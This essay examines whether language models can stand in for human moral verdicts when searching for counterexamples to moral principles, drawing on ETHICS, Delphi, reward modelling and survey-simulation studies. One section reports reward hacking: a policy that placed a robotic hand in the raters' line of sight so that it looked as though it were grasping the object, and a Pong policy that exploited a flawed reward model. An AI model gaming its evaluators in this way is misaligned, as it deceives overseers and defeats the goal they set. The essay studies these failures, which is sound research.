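# Language models as stand-ins for human moral verdicts: how well they predict people, and whether a search for counterexamples can exploit them

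## What does it mean to let a language model stand in for human moral verdicts?

In moral philosophy, a counterexample is a case where a general principle implies one verdict but people's judgment of the case points to another. Philosophers have mostly invented such cases themselves and relied on their own judgment of them, perhaps after asking colleagues. Language models could do both jobs. One model can write thousands of cases, and another can stand in for human moral verdicts by predicting what people would think of each case. How far to trust the results depends on how well the second model predicts people and on whether the search for counterexamples favors its mistakes. A search that keeps only the most striking cases may be keeping the ones the model got most wrong.

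### The transplant surgeon

Under the principle "maximise lives saved", the right act is always the one that leaves the most people alive. This principle is similar to but simpler than classical utilitarianism, which requires agents to produce the most well-being overall, and the same case is a problem for both. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on consequentialism, five hospital patients will each die without a new organ. A sixth person, in for routine tests, has tissue that matches all five. A surgeon could save the five by cutting him up for his organs, and nothing else will save them. The lives-saved principle requires the surgeon to operate, which most people find abominable.

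The entry also stipulates that the recipients will recover fully, nobody will learn where the organs came from, the surgeon will escape punishment, and she knows all this with high probability. Without the secrecy, patients would start to fear hospitals and some would die from staying away, so operating might lead to more deaths than it prevented. The principle would then agree with the popular verdict, and the case would not test the principle. Good counterexamples are fiddly to write because the author has to rule out every way the principle could reach the popular answer.

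A reaction to an imaginary hospital can count against a principle because the principle covers every possible choice, so a single exception refutes it, even one that never happened. The Philosophers' Magazine sets out the logic with a case about knowledge: the theory predicts that the case will be one of knowledge, it clearly isn't, and so the theory is false. The transplant argument has the same form. It also fits a classification by the philosopher Roy Sorensen, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* (1996). One of his two types of thought experiment refutes a statement by showing that something the statement rules out as impossible is possible. The verdict on the case must come from somewhere other than the principle, because a judgment reached by consulting the principle can't be used to test it.

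The remaining premise is that operating is clearly wrong, and the evidence for it is usually informal. In a 1985 passage reproduced on the economics website Econlib, the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson reports how people responded to her own version of the case: "Everybody to whom I have put this second hypothetical case says, No". She doesn't say how many people she asked. Some utilitarians reject the premise, arguing that moral intuitions evolved to fit normal situations and shouldn't be trusted in one this bizarre.

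The standard account of the method leaves room for that reply. The political philosopher John Rawls called it reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts principles and judgments to each other, in the light of argument and theory, until they agree. Not every gut reaction counts. Following Rawls, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* defines considered judgments as those made by someone who is able to reach the right decision (reasonably well informed, for example), is in a fit state to do so (not scared or upset) and wants to do so (with nothing to gain or lose from the answer). Even these are only "provisional fixed points". So a verdict on a case is evidence against a principle, and its strength depends on how much trust the verdict deserves.

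Most utilitarians respond to Transplant by repairing the principle. One repair counts killing someone as worse than letting someone die. Critics then stipulate that the five are dying from attempted murders, so that operating reduces the number of killings too. Another repair has each agent give extra weight to the killings she commits herself. Critics respond with a surgeon who wounded the five in the first place, although according to the consequentialism entry, many people find the verdict less clear in this case. Each repair calls for a new case made to fit it, and this cycle looks like something a machine could carry out.

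### Automating the search

An automated version needs five steps.

1. Someone states a principle, P, precisely enough that it implies a verdict on any case.
2. A generator, most naturally a language model, writes a case, x.
3. The system works out the principle's verdict, P(x). For "maximise lives saved" this is counting. For a vaguer principle another model has to read the case and apply the rule, and it can slip.
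4. A judge gives a verdict on the same case without consulting the principle.
5. The system computes a score that is high when the two verdicts conflict. The generator writes more cases, perhaps learning from the earlier scores, and the top scorers go to whoever is testing the principle.

If verdicts run from 0 (clearly wrong) to 1 (clearly permissible), the score can be the distance between the principle's verdict and the judge's. In Transplant, the principle's verdict on operating is 1. If the judge's is 0.05, the score is 0.95. For an ambulance driver who takes the road to five casualties instead of the road to one, the principle's verdict might be 1 and the judge's 0.95. The score would then be 0.05, and the search would discard the case.

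Three kinds of verdict could be used to judge a case x. Considered judgment, J(x), is the verdict people would hold after reflection and free of distorting influences. Philosophers want this verdict, but nobody can observe it directly. The human verdict, H(x), is what a stated group of people answer when asked, usually summarised as a mean rating or a majority. The choice of summary affects the result. If 60% of the group accept an act (scored 1) and 40% reject it (scored 0), the mean is 0.6 but the majority verdict is 1. The stand-in's verdict, M(x), is the output of a language model used in place of people's answers.

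M can be a general model prompted to answer as a survey participant would, or a moral classifier, which is a model trained on people's labelled judgments. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI with Shared Human Values*, built a well-known dataset for such classifiers, with over 130,000 examples. Crowd workers wrote most of the scenarios, other workers relabelled them, and the team discarded those with low agreement. The team wanted cases that were clear-cut under ordinary assumptions, so "I broke into a building" is labelled wrong, although a firefighter might do it to rescue someone. This is a sensible way to get clean labels, but it sets aside cases like the firefighter, which a search for counterexamples to "never break into a building" would be trying to find.

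M is attractive mainly because it saves money and time. Suppose a search scores 10,000 cases, and fifty people judge each one, taking half a minute per case. They would spend more than 4,000 hours reading, which would cost roughly 30,000 dollars even at the US federal minimum wage. If the generator learns from its scores, each round also has to wait for the raters. A language model can score the same cases far faster and for much less money, and can rescore them whenever someone amends the principle.

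### Two gaps

Using M as the judge means accepting two substitutions. People's verdicts stand for considered judgment (the first layer), and the model's output stands for people's verdicts (the second layer). Simple arithmetic separates them:

$$P(x) - M(x) = [P(x) - J(x)] + [J(x) - H(x)] + [H(x) - M(x)]$$

The search measures only the left-hand side. The philosopher cares about the first bracket on the right, which is the conflict between the principle and considered judgment. The second bracket is the gap from J to H, and the third is the gap from H to M.

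A made-up example shows how the gaps can mislead. Suppose the principle permits an act, so P(x) is 1, and the stand-in's verdict is 0.2. The score is 0.8, which is high. If people would in fact rate the act at 0.9, the stand-in's prediction is wrong and the search has produced a false counterexample, because people agree with the principle. Now suppose people also say 0.2 but would say 0.9 after proper reflection. The stand-in has predicted people perfectly, but the case still isn't good evidence against the principle. Hard-line utilitarians think Transplant itself is like this. The errors can also hide a real conflict, so that the search passes over a case it should have kept.

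The first substitution has defenders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on reflective equilibrium describes several "public" versions of the method, one of which draws on survey data. Another, from the political theorist Alice Baderin, uses the public's verdicts on particular cases but not their theories. She argues that philosophers' principles almost inevitably influence their verdicts on cases, while the public's verdicts are mostly independent of their principles. On this view, H may be better evidence than the philosopher's own reaction, even though people's verdicts can shift with things like the order of the questions. It's less clear that M has this advantage, because a model trained on large amounts of text has probably absorbed philosophers' arguments about Transplant along with everyone else's reactions to it.

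### How a reward model is made

The same bottleneck arose in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. For many tasks, nobody can write the reward down. People can recognise a good backflip, but they would struggle to define one in terms of joint angles. Having them rate every attempt is impractical, because training may take hundreds or thousands of hours of attempts. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) dealt with this by training a second model, called a reward model, to predict what the raters would prefer.

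Their raters watched two clips of a simulated robot or a video game, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. The reward model assigned a number to each moment of a clip, and the sum over the clip, R, predicted the choice:

$$\text{probability of preferring clip 1} = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

Two clips with equal sums each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring clip's chance to 73%, and a lead of two raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. The team also allowed for a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, since people make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better. Meanwhile, a third component, the policy, controls the robot or plays the game and is trained to increase its predicted reward. Raters then compare new clips of its behaviour,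 and the cycle repeats.

With 700 comparisons, the policies nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on a set of simulated robotics tasks, and a simulated robot learned backflips from 900 comparisons in less than an hour. Raters gave feedback on under 1% of the policy's interactions with its environment. The team estimated 5,000 labels at about five hours of work. Developers later applied the same method to chatbots, where people compare replies instead of clips and the policy is the chatbot.

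### From reward models to counterexamples

The parts of this system have close counterparts in the counterexample search.

| | Learning from human feedback | Counterexample search |
|---|---|---|
| What the designers want | Behaviour that is really good | Considered judgment, J |
| What people supply | Comparisons of outputs | Human verdicts, H |
| What replaces people | Reward model | Stand-in, M |
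| What adapts to the score | Policy | Generator |
| What it produces | Movements, replies | Cases, x |
| What earns a high score | A high predicted rating | Conflict between P(x) and M(x) |

The comparison is useful because researchers have already catalogued the problems with what the left-hand column describes. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) sorts these problems by whether they arise in the human feedback, the reward model or the policy. The first two categories closely match the two layers.

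Human raters miss things, and a policy can exploit what they miss. In one experiment that Casper and colleagues describe, raters saw flat images of a robotic hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The policy learned to move the hand into the raters' line of sight to the object, which looked the same to them as reaching for it. A reward model that predicted those raters perfectly would still have rewarded the wrong movement, because of the gap from J to H. This gap is hard to detect from inside the system because reward models are usually tested by whether people approve of the resulting behaviour, and human approval is also what they learned from.

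The reward model can fail even when the labels are perfect. Christiano and colleagues ran a variant in which the reward model learned only from comparisons gathered at the start of training. These runs used synthetic labels computed from the game's true score, so rater error played no part. On Pong, the table-tennis video game, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points without learning to win any, which led to extremely long, repetitive rallies. The reward model had captured part of the goal and the policy maximised that part, so the failure came entirely from the gap between H and M. Casper and colleagues call the problem fundamental, meaning that fully overcoming it would take a different method. Many different reward functions can fit the same human data, even with infinite data, so a good fit on labelled examples does not guarantee that the model will judge unfamiliar ones correctly.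 They add that strong optimisation against an imperfect proxy tends to produce poor results on the real goal.

Their remaining category, problems with the policy, concerns the generator. Reinforcement learning tends to make a language model's outputs less diverse, so a generator trained on conflict scores might produce the same high-scoring plot repeatedly.

The mapping is loose in several places, most importantly in the score. A policy gains from a high predicted rating, so it benefits when the rating is an overestimate. The search rewards conflict between the principle and the stand-in's verdict, so the errors that help it depend on the principle. If the principle is "maximise lives saved" and the search is restricted to acts that it requires, the helpful errors are false condemnations, where the stand-in rates as wrong an act that most people accept. A gruesome but justified emergency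 amputation might be an example. If the principle is "never break a promise", they are false approvals, where the stand-in accepts a broken promise that most people condemn. The principle also limits the search, because the generator has to find an act that the principle endorses, not just one that the stand-in condemns. This may rule out some of the nonsense that an unconstrained policy can produce. It helps less if a model also computes P(x), because a confusingly written case could then score well by making that model misapply the principle.

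The stand-in may also differ from a reward model in how it is trained. Christiano and colleagues kept collecting comparisons on the policy's latest behaviour, which stopped the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model. A search that uses an off-the-shelf language model and never updates it is closer to their Pong variant, which lacked these ongoing comparisons.

The search has an advantage over a deployed chatbot, which keeps producing replies that no rater will ever see, because its output is a short list of cases that people can read. A philosopher with ten promising counterexamples can put all ten to a few hundred people before publishing any. That check would expose most of the false counterexamples on the list. It would not identify cases on which people would change their minds after reflection, and it could not recover real counterexamples that the stand-in scored too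 low to make the list.

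## How well do classifiers trained on moral judgments predict people's verdicts?

The most direct way to build a stand-in is to collect human verdicts and train a model to reproduce them. ETHICS and Delphi have both done this on a large scale, and on everyday cases the best models now match people's labels more than nine times in ten. Whether that makes them good enough to act as judges depends largely on which cases the researchers put in the test.

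### What ETHICS asks a model to predict

ETHICS, the dataset from Hendrycks and colleagues, has five tasks, each loosely based on a tradition in moral thought. The last two columns below give accuracy on the ordinary Test set and on a Hard Test set for RoBERTa-large and ALBERT-xxlarge, the strongest language models the team trained in 2020.

| Task | What the model predicts | Agreement needed to keep an item | Guessing | RoBERTa, Test / Hard | ALBERT, Test / Hard |
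|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justice | Whether a reason for unequal treatment, or a claim that someone deserves something, is reasonable | 4 of 5 workers | 6.3% | 56.7 / 38.0 | 59.9 / 38.2 |
| Deontology | Whether an excuse for refusing a request, or a duty attached to a role, is reasonable | 4 of 5 workers | 6.3% | 60.3 / 30.8 | 64.1 / 37.2 |
| Virtue ethics | Whether a character trait fits someone's behaviour | 3 of 3 workers | 8.2% | 53.0 / 25.5 | 64.1 / 37.8 |
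| Utilitarianism | Which of two scenarios is more pleasant | Majority of 7 workers | 50% | 79.5 / 62.9 | 81.9 / 67.4 |
| Commonsense morality | Whether the narrator clearly should not have done something | 4 of 5 workers, or 95% of online votes | 50% | 90.4 / 63.4 | 85.1 / 59.0 |

The workers wrote many items in pairs that differ only slightly, so a classifier can't label both correctly from the topic alone. In one version of an elevator scenario, Eric holds the door for a man running towards it, and in the other he presses the button to close it. The short commonsense scenarios came in similar pairs, one with a clearly wrong act and one without. About 11,000 longer scenarios came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. The team kept only posts with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement.

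The team excluded some disputes before the voting stage. It avoided asking workers about divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment, and it cut highly political or sexual posts from the Reddit material.

The labels come from English speakers in the United States, Canada and Great Britain. To check whether people elsewhere would agree, the team had ten workers from India relabel each short commonsense test scenario. Their majority verdict matched the original label 93.9% of the time, and the team suspects that many of the mismatches came from idioms and misunderstandings. As a rough guide, then, a model that scores around 95% agrees with the labels about as well as another group of people does.

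### Test and Hard Test

The scores for justice, deontology and virtue are low partly because the items in these tasks come in groups of four or five, and a model gets credit only if it classifies the whole group correctly. Flipping a coin for each item would get a group of four right about 6% of the time, which is why the scores for guessing are so low. ALBERT's 59.9% on justice would correspond to about 88% on single items if its errors were independent. The commonsense and utilitarian scores don't need this adjustment.

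The team built the Hard Test using adversarial filtration, which removes easy items to stop models from scoring well through accidental cues, such as a word that appears mostly in the "wrong" scenarios. The team trained two small models on 80% of the candidate items and measured their errors on the other 20%. It repeated this five times with different splits, so that every candidate received an error score averaged over the two models. The items with the highest error became the Hard Test, and a sample of the rest became the ordinary Test set.

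RoBERTa's commonsense accuracy was 90.4% on the ordinary items and 63.4% on the hard ones, where guessing gets 50%. BERT-base, an earlier and smaller model, fell from 86.5% to 48.7%, slightly worse than guessing. GPT-3, which had a few worked examples in its prompt (32 for short scenarios, eight for long ones) but no further training, fell only from 73.3% to 66.0%. GPT-3's drop was probably smaller partly because the two filtering models were cut-down versions of BERT and RoBERTa, so the filter picked out items that are hard for that family of models. GPT-3 also had less opportunity to learn the dataset's accidental cues.

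Some of the fall may come from wrong labels rather than moral difficulty. A mislabelled item also produces a high error, so the filter would tend to collect such items. The team describes an extra round of agreement checks for the ordinary Test set but not for the hard one. Even so, the 27-point gap for RoBERTa shows how much accuracy depends on the choice of cases, even within the same pool of everyday scenarios.

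### A reward model for pleasantness

The utilitarianism task resembles reward modelling. Workers wrote pairs of scenarios and ranked them by how pleasant they would be for the person in them, from the viewpoint of a typical American. From these rankings alone, the model has to learn a function U that gives each scenario a number, so that U(s₁) > U(s₂) whenever people rank s₁ above s₂. The team preferred rankings to ratings partly because a coarse rating scale would make it hard to separate scenarios that are about equally good.

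For a pair in which people prefer s₁, training minimises the loss

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(U(s_1) - U(s_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

If the two numbers are equal, the loss is 0.69. It is 0.13 if s₁'s number is two points higher than the other scenario's and 2.13 if it is two points lower, so training raises the preferred scenario's number and lowers the other's. This is the formula Christiano and colleagues used for video clips, written differently. Dividing the top and bottom of their preference probability by e^(R₁) gives σ(R₁ − R₂), and the loss is minus its logarithm. U is therefore a reward model for pleasantness, trained on the same kind of signal as developers' reward models for chatbots.

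Its numbers also show that a function can rank most pairs correctly and still score some scenarios oddly. RoBERTa's version gave larger prizes lower scores, with 15.2 for winning $100,000, 14.9 for winning $101,000 and 11.5 for winning $101,101. It rated seeing lots of starving people (−7.8) as less bad than seeing one starving child (−10.9), and the death of everyone on Earth as less bad than the narrator being in a severe car accident. Errors like these have little effect on accuracy in a test of everyday pairs, because few of those pairs depend on the difference between one victim and many, but counterexamples to "maximise lives saved" do depend on it.

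U also returns a number for any text, even a meaningless string of letters, because the team did not give it an option to return no score. A generator that writes cases for such a judge will always get a score, whether or not the case makes sense.

### Delphi and the Norm Bank

ETHICS was mainly a test, whereas Delphi was an attempt to build a model that predicts Americans' moral judgments of everyday situations. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues describe it in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025). Delphi takes a short phrase and returns a short verdict. For example, it classifies killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong.

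The training data is the Commonsense Norm Bank, which contains about 1.7 million judgments. Nearly 1.5 million come from Social Chemistry, a set of rules of thumb about everyday conduct. Most of the rest come from Moral Stories, which pairs moral and immoral actions in short narratives. Smaller parts come from ETHICS and Social Bias Frames, a set of annotated offensive online posts.

The team used templates to convert these sources into a common format. "It is kind to protect the feelings of others" became a statement to agree with, and an automatic rule produced its opposite, "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", as a statement to disagree with. Other templates turned actions into questions, or attached a situation and an intention to them. Many of the 1.7 million entries are therefore variations on a smaller number of human answers, rather than cases that somebody considered separately.

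Delphi is an 11-billion-parameter language model that was trained on commonsense questions before it was trained on moral judgments. It responds to a statement with "agree" or "disagree", and to a situation with a class (good, discretionary or bad) and a phrase such as "it's rude" or "it's understandable". Neither format shows how many people would give that answer.

Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi was 92.8% accurate on held-out Norm Bank items. For each of 1,000 items, three crowd workers judged whether Delphi's answer was plausible, and the majority decided. This test is easier than comparing the model's verdicts with ones collected from people beforehand, since people can find an answer plausible that they wouldn't have given themselves. On the same benchmark, GPT-3 scored 60.2% with no examples in its prompt and 82.8% with some, while GPT-4 scored 79.5% with none. GPT-3's improvement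 suggests that much of its initial gap with Delphi came from unfamiliarity with the kind of answer the dataset uses. Delphi reached 86.9% with only a thousandth of the training data, so most of what it needed was probably already in the underlying model.

Delphi makes some errors that people rarely make. Jiang and colleagues give "performing genocide if it creates jobs" as an example of an unusual query that Delphi gets wrong, and they built a hybrid version with explicit moral rules to handle such queries. The hybrid scored 3.7 points higher than Delphi on a collection of morally charged queries from users of the public demo, but 2.0 points lower on the Norm Bank. Unfortunately, counterexamples to consequentialist principles are often built the same way, by joining a horrific act to a respectable benefit.

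### What the critics objected to

Delphi's first version appeared in 2021 and drew a lot of criticism. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) made the most systematic case against it in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, arguing that a system of this kind is unsafe however accurate it is. They are concerned with machines that issue moral judgments, but several of their points also apply to using models to predict survey responses.

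Delphi judges snippets of text with almost no context. "Stealing money if you are bored" omits who is stealing and from whom. Another snippet, about stabbing someone with a cheeseburger, could mean either that the cheeseburger is the weapon or that the victim has it. Talat and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants resolved moral dilemmas differently in virtual reality than on paper, so even a clear text may not elicit the verdict people would give in the situation itself.

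Jiang and colleagues can partly reply that Delphi responds to context when the snippet contains it. They wrote 259 situations that add details to a simple act, and Delphi's verdicts always moved in the same direction as people's, and by a matching amount 74.5% of the time. But the added context is usually a single clause, while Transplant needs a paragraph of stipulations. Hendrycks and colleagues cut off the input to their classifiers at 64 tokens, around fifty words, for every task except commonsense morality, and most statements of Transplant would not fit within that limit.

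Talat and colleagues also point out that many of Delphi's verdicts aren't moral judgments. Delphi labeled drinking soy milk with a soy allergy "bad", which is presumably a judgment about health. It gave the same output, "you shouldn't", for a Mormon drinking coffee and a pregnant woman drinking coffee, which doesn't distinguish a religious rule from medical advice. Jiang and colleagues defend the breadth of the Norm Bank by citing work in moral psychology that finds no coherent line between moral norms and social conventions. That may justify including table manners, but it doesn't obviously justify including health advice about allergies.

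This objection is damaging for a counterexample search because it means the search can report false conflicts. Take the principle that an act is wrong only if it affects someone besides the agent. A man with a soy allergy, alone at home, drinks a glass of soy milk. The principle permits this, the classifier returns "it's bad", and the search reports a conflict. But people who call the act bad mean that it is unwise, and if asked, they would probably say it isn't morally wrong. A more accurate classifier would make the same mistake, because it would still be predicting whether people call the act bad rather than whether they consider it morally wrong.

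Jiang and colleagues present Delphi as a description of what people think. Talat and colleagues' main objection is that it also prescribes, because outputting "it's wrong" about a new case amounts to telling someone what to do, whatever the system's makers intended. They also object that Delphi treats the average opinion as the correct one. Averaging works for guessing the weight of an ox, where there is a fact to converge on. They contrast this with prejudice against Roma people, which is the majority view in some parts of Europe and which a model trained on majority opinion could learn.

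Jiang and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They released the Norm Bank as a record of particular people's judgments, without endorsing them, and say that Delphi "certainly is not ready" to be an authority on everyday ethical decisions. They acknowledge that its annotators were mainly educated, white Americans, and that a model built from the bottom up will absorb shared prejudices. Following Rawls, they propose that general principles and the crowd's judgments be used to correct each other. They still defend starting with the crowd, because choosing the principles directly would give researchers' own values more influence, and they cite evidence of moral agreement across cultures. Talat and colleagues also complained that the original 2021 preprint represented almost exclusively the perspectives of computer scientists. Its revised version, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues' *Can Machines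 Learn Morality?*, adds the philosopher Regina Rini as an author and includes a section on possible counterarguments.

A philosopher who uses a classifier only to guess what a survey would find can accept most of this criticism. Talat and colleagues allow that a model could be used to describe a population's moral views if it is validated against established methods such as surveys, and the second layer requires nothing more. The charge of prescription applies to the first layer, where the philosopher treats the majority's verdict as evidence about considered judgment. In the example of prejudice against Roma people, that verdict would be bad evidence, however well the classifier predicted it.

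### Where newer models stand

The accuracies from 2020 are out of date. In *ProMoral-Bench*, Thomas, Shiromani and colleagues (2026) tested four models from 2025 with ten styles of prompt and no special training. On short ETHICS scenarios, accuracy with each model's best prompt was 96% for GPT-4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4, 93% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 92% for DeepSeek-V3.1. These figures are close to the Indian workers' 93.9%, although the samples differ. ETHICS has also been public since 2020, so some of the models may have been trained on its items.

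The same models did much worse on Scruples, a set of longer real-life dilemmas from the Reddit forum that supplied the long ETHICS scenarios. Their best scores were 60%, 66%, 60% and 59%, in the same order. These scores aren't directly comparable with those on ETHICS, because Scruples has five possible answers (the author is at fault, the other person is, everybody is, nobody is, or there is too little information), so random guessing would get about 20% there and 50% on ETHICS. Still, each model disagreed with the recorded verdict on at least a third of these ordinary quarrels between flatmates and relatives, so the models are some way from reliable.

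Another experiment suggests that models pick up much of this ability before anyone trains them on moral labels. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) used four open-weight models trained to predict text but not to act as chatbots. Without using human labels, their method gives each case a provisional label, then repeatedly revises the labels so that each is easy for the model to predict from the others and none contradict each other.

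For all four models, the resulting labels matched people's on at least 81% of a Norm Bank sample. On commonsense morality, agreement was 86% for Llama-3.1-8B and 96% for Mistral-7B. Utilitarianism was the hardest ETHICS task, with agreement of 60% for both of those models and 82% for the much larger Llama-3.1-70B. Alizadeh and colleagues turned every task into single true-or-false items, so these numbers can't be compared with the group scores from 2020.

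This suggests that a general model may not need training on labeled moral judgments, which would make a stand-in easier to build. It is less clear how the method would handle disputed cases. Labels that fit together well could reflect the majority's view or, just as easily, that of one consistent faction, and the benchmarks contain too few disputed cases to tell which.

### Why a high score doesn't qualify a judge

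A model that scored 100% on ETHICS would have shown that it can recognise the majority verdict on cases where the majority is overwhelming and the circumstances are ordinary. A search for counterexamples mostly involves other cases, which tend to have competing considerations, like the firefighter's break-in, or circumstances that nobody has encountered. The ETHICS team also avoided mercy killing and capital punishment, which are among the topics on which moral principles most often conflict.

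A good counterexample need not be disputed. Most people condemn the transplant surgeon, and a case that splits people evenly is weak evidence against any principle. This makes the problem worse for the judge, because it mainly has to distinguish cases that nearly everyone condemns from cases that divide people, and the training data contains hardly any labelled examples of the second kind. ETHICS did include about 1,000 contested Reddit scenarios, with votes split between 40% and 60%, to test whether classifiers would be less certain about them than about clear ones. Given one contested and one clear scenario, RoBERTa was less certain about the contested one 69% of the time, BERT-large 58% and ALBERT 56%, compared with 50% by chance. So when one of these classifiers gives an act a 95% chance of being wrong, that is poor evidence that people agree about it.

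The agreement filter can also let disputed cases through as if they were settled. Suppose 60% of people would call an act wrong and 40% would not. Five randomly chosen workers will reach a four-to-one or unanimous verdict about 42% of the time, and roughly a fifth of those verdicts will match the minority view. Such cases enter the dataset with nothing to distinguish them from clear ones like kicking a dog. Avoiding divisive topics reduces their number, but those that remain train the classifier to be confident about acts on which people disagree.

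To show that a model can serve as the judge, a test would need cases like those the search produces, including strange and divisive ones, and a record of how many people in a stated group gave each answer. The search scores how far apart two verdicts are, so the judge has to predict a mean rating or a proportion. ETHICS and the Norm Bank can only test whether the judge gives the right label, such as acceptable or unacceptable.

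## How well do prompted models answer moral surveys in people's place?

Psychologists who study moral judgment usually ask people to read a short story and rate the act on a scale rather than label it, then report the mean rating. A general language model can answer the same questionnaire without any training on moral labels, and it returns a number for each case, which a counterexample search needs. The model's ratings follow people's closely across the whole range from cruelty to heroism, but much less closely on cases that divide people. Correlation, the statistic researchers usually report, can hide this difference.

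### How to simulate a participant

Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, use a typical method. They had five models answer an existing survey in place of the original participants. In the survey, a physician, Dr Bauer, learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatments that never took place, and either stays silent or reports the fraud to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper.

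1. The prompt tells the model that it is taking part in a psychology survey, that there are no right answers, and that it should answer as a member of the public and not as an expert in ethics.
2. It may add a persona. Wu and Dreher gave an age, a gender and student status, drawn at random to match the make-up of the human sample.
3. It may also include a few cases that people have already rated, to show the model how people use the scale.
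4. The story (the "vignette") follows, in one of its four versions.
5. The model rates 12 statements about Dr Bauer's motives and 16 traits of his character from 1 to 6, without explaining its answers.
6. The researchers repeat the query with a new persona until they have 200 valid responses for each version.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly produces different answers, partly because the personas differ and partly because models generate words with some randomness. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. At 0, the model almost always gives its most likely answer. Wu and Dreher used 0.8.

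The mean of the 200 responses then replaces the human mean. Wu and Dreher point out that further responses are repeated samples from one system, not answers from different people, so collecting more of them averages out the random part of the stand-in's error but leaves any consistent bias unchanged.

### GPT-3.5 and 464 scenarios

*Can AI language models replace human participants?* (Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) made this approach popular. The team showed GPT-3.5 some examples, 16 scenarios in all, then had it rate 464 others from five published papers on a scale from −4 (very immoral) to 4 (very moral). The acts included shouting at a waiter, stealing someone's parking spot and rescuing a person from an oncoming car. The model's ratings correlated with people's average ratings at .95, where 1 is a perfect correlation. In the one dataset that the team broke down by gender and age,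 the correlation stayed above .93 for every group. GPT-3.5 also outperformed Delphi, and the team checked that it hadn't simply memorised the scenarios.

Dillion and colleagues suggest that moral judgments may be unusually easy to predict because they depend heavily on a few features, such as an intentional agent, damage and a vulnerable victim. A short story usually states these explicitly. If this explanation is right, GPT-3.5 should do worse when considerations compete, and the researchers found two examples. People condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but GPT-3.5 did not. GPT-3.5 also rated killing enemies in war more harshly than people did.

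The second mismatch could produce a false or exaggerated counterexample to the principle that soldiers may kill enemy combatants. Two such mismatches hardly affect a correlation over 464 scenarios, but the scenarios involved are closer to the cases philosophers argue about than shouting at a waiter is.

Dillion and colleagues suggested using models to try out half-formed hypotheses, pilot survey questions, and corroborate human data after collecting it. Despite their paper's title, they did not propose replacing people, and they called their result "just one anecdote". They also warned that a model can act as only a single participant, because it tends to reduce the range of human opinion to the most common one, and that it is probably most accurate about Western English speakers. A counterexample search fits their suggestion of trying out hypotheses if people later judge the cases it finds.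 Otherwise, the search relies on the model far more than they recommended.

### Sixty situations and nine scores

In a 2025 paper in *Scientific Reports*, Matthew Grizzard and colleagues compared ratings from two models, GPT-4o and the version of GPT-3.5 that Dillion and colleagues had used, with the average ratings of 940 people on 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations. The correlations were again high, but the models' ratings differed clearly from people's in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) summarises the results.

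One model used only nine different scores for the 60 situations and the other used 16, while people's averages took 57 different values. This comparison may be a little unfair to the models, because an average over hundreds of people can land almost anywhere on a scale, while one person answering on a nine-point scale could use at most nine values. But repeated scores would still be a problem in a search. If the stand-in gave the same rating to two acts that the principle permits, both would get the same conflict score, and the scores wouldn't show which act people would find more objectionable.

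### Why a high correlation can hide wrong verdicts

Correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together. For people's ratings H and the stand-in's ratings M over a set of cases, it is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (H_i - \bar H)(M_i - \bar M)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (H_i - \bar H)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (M_i - \bar M)^2}}$$

where the bars mark means. The formula subtracts each side's own mean and divides by its own spread, so a stand-in that rates every act too high by the same amount still gets a perfect 1. Cases far from the mean contribute most to the sums, so good predictions at the extremes can outweigh bad ones in the middle.

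In a made-up example, people rate eight acts from 0 (clearly wrong) to 1 (clearly permissible), and any rating above 0.5 counts as acceptable. A lenient stand-in adds 0.15 to every human rating. A second stand-in matches the human ratings of the clear acts exactly but swaps the ratings of the two contested ones.

| Act | People | Lenient stand-in | Muddled stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
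| 2 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.40 | **0.55** | **0.60** |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.75 | **0.40** |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 7 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Correlation with people | | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Average error | | 0.15 | 0.05 |

The bold ratings fall on the wrong side of 0.5. The lenient stand-in gets act 4 wrong despite its perfect correlation, but a researcher could easily fix this by using a few human ratings to find the constant error and subtracting it. The muddled stand-in gets both contested acts wrong, yet its correlation is .95, the same as GPT-3.5's. Reporting average error instead of correlation would make the muddled stand-in look better than the lenient one. Rescaling its ratings can't fix them, because they put the contested acts in the wrong order. A researcher would have to test the contested acts separately to catch this.

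This means a model can reach a correlation of .95 across scenarios ranging from very immoral to very moral and still get most of the close calls wrong. It doesn't prove that GPT-3.5 erred in the same way.

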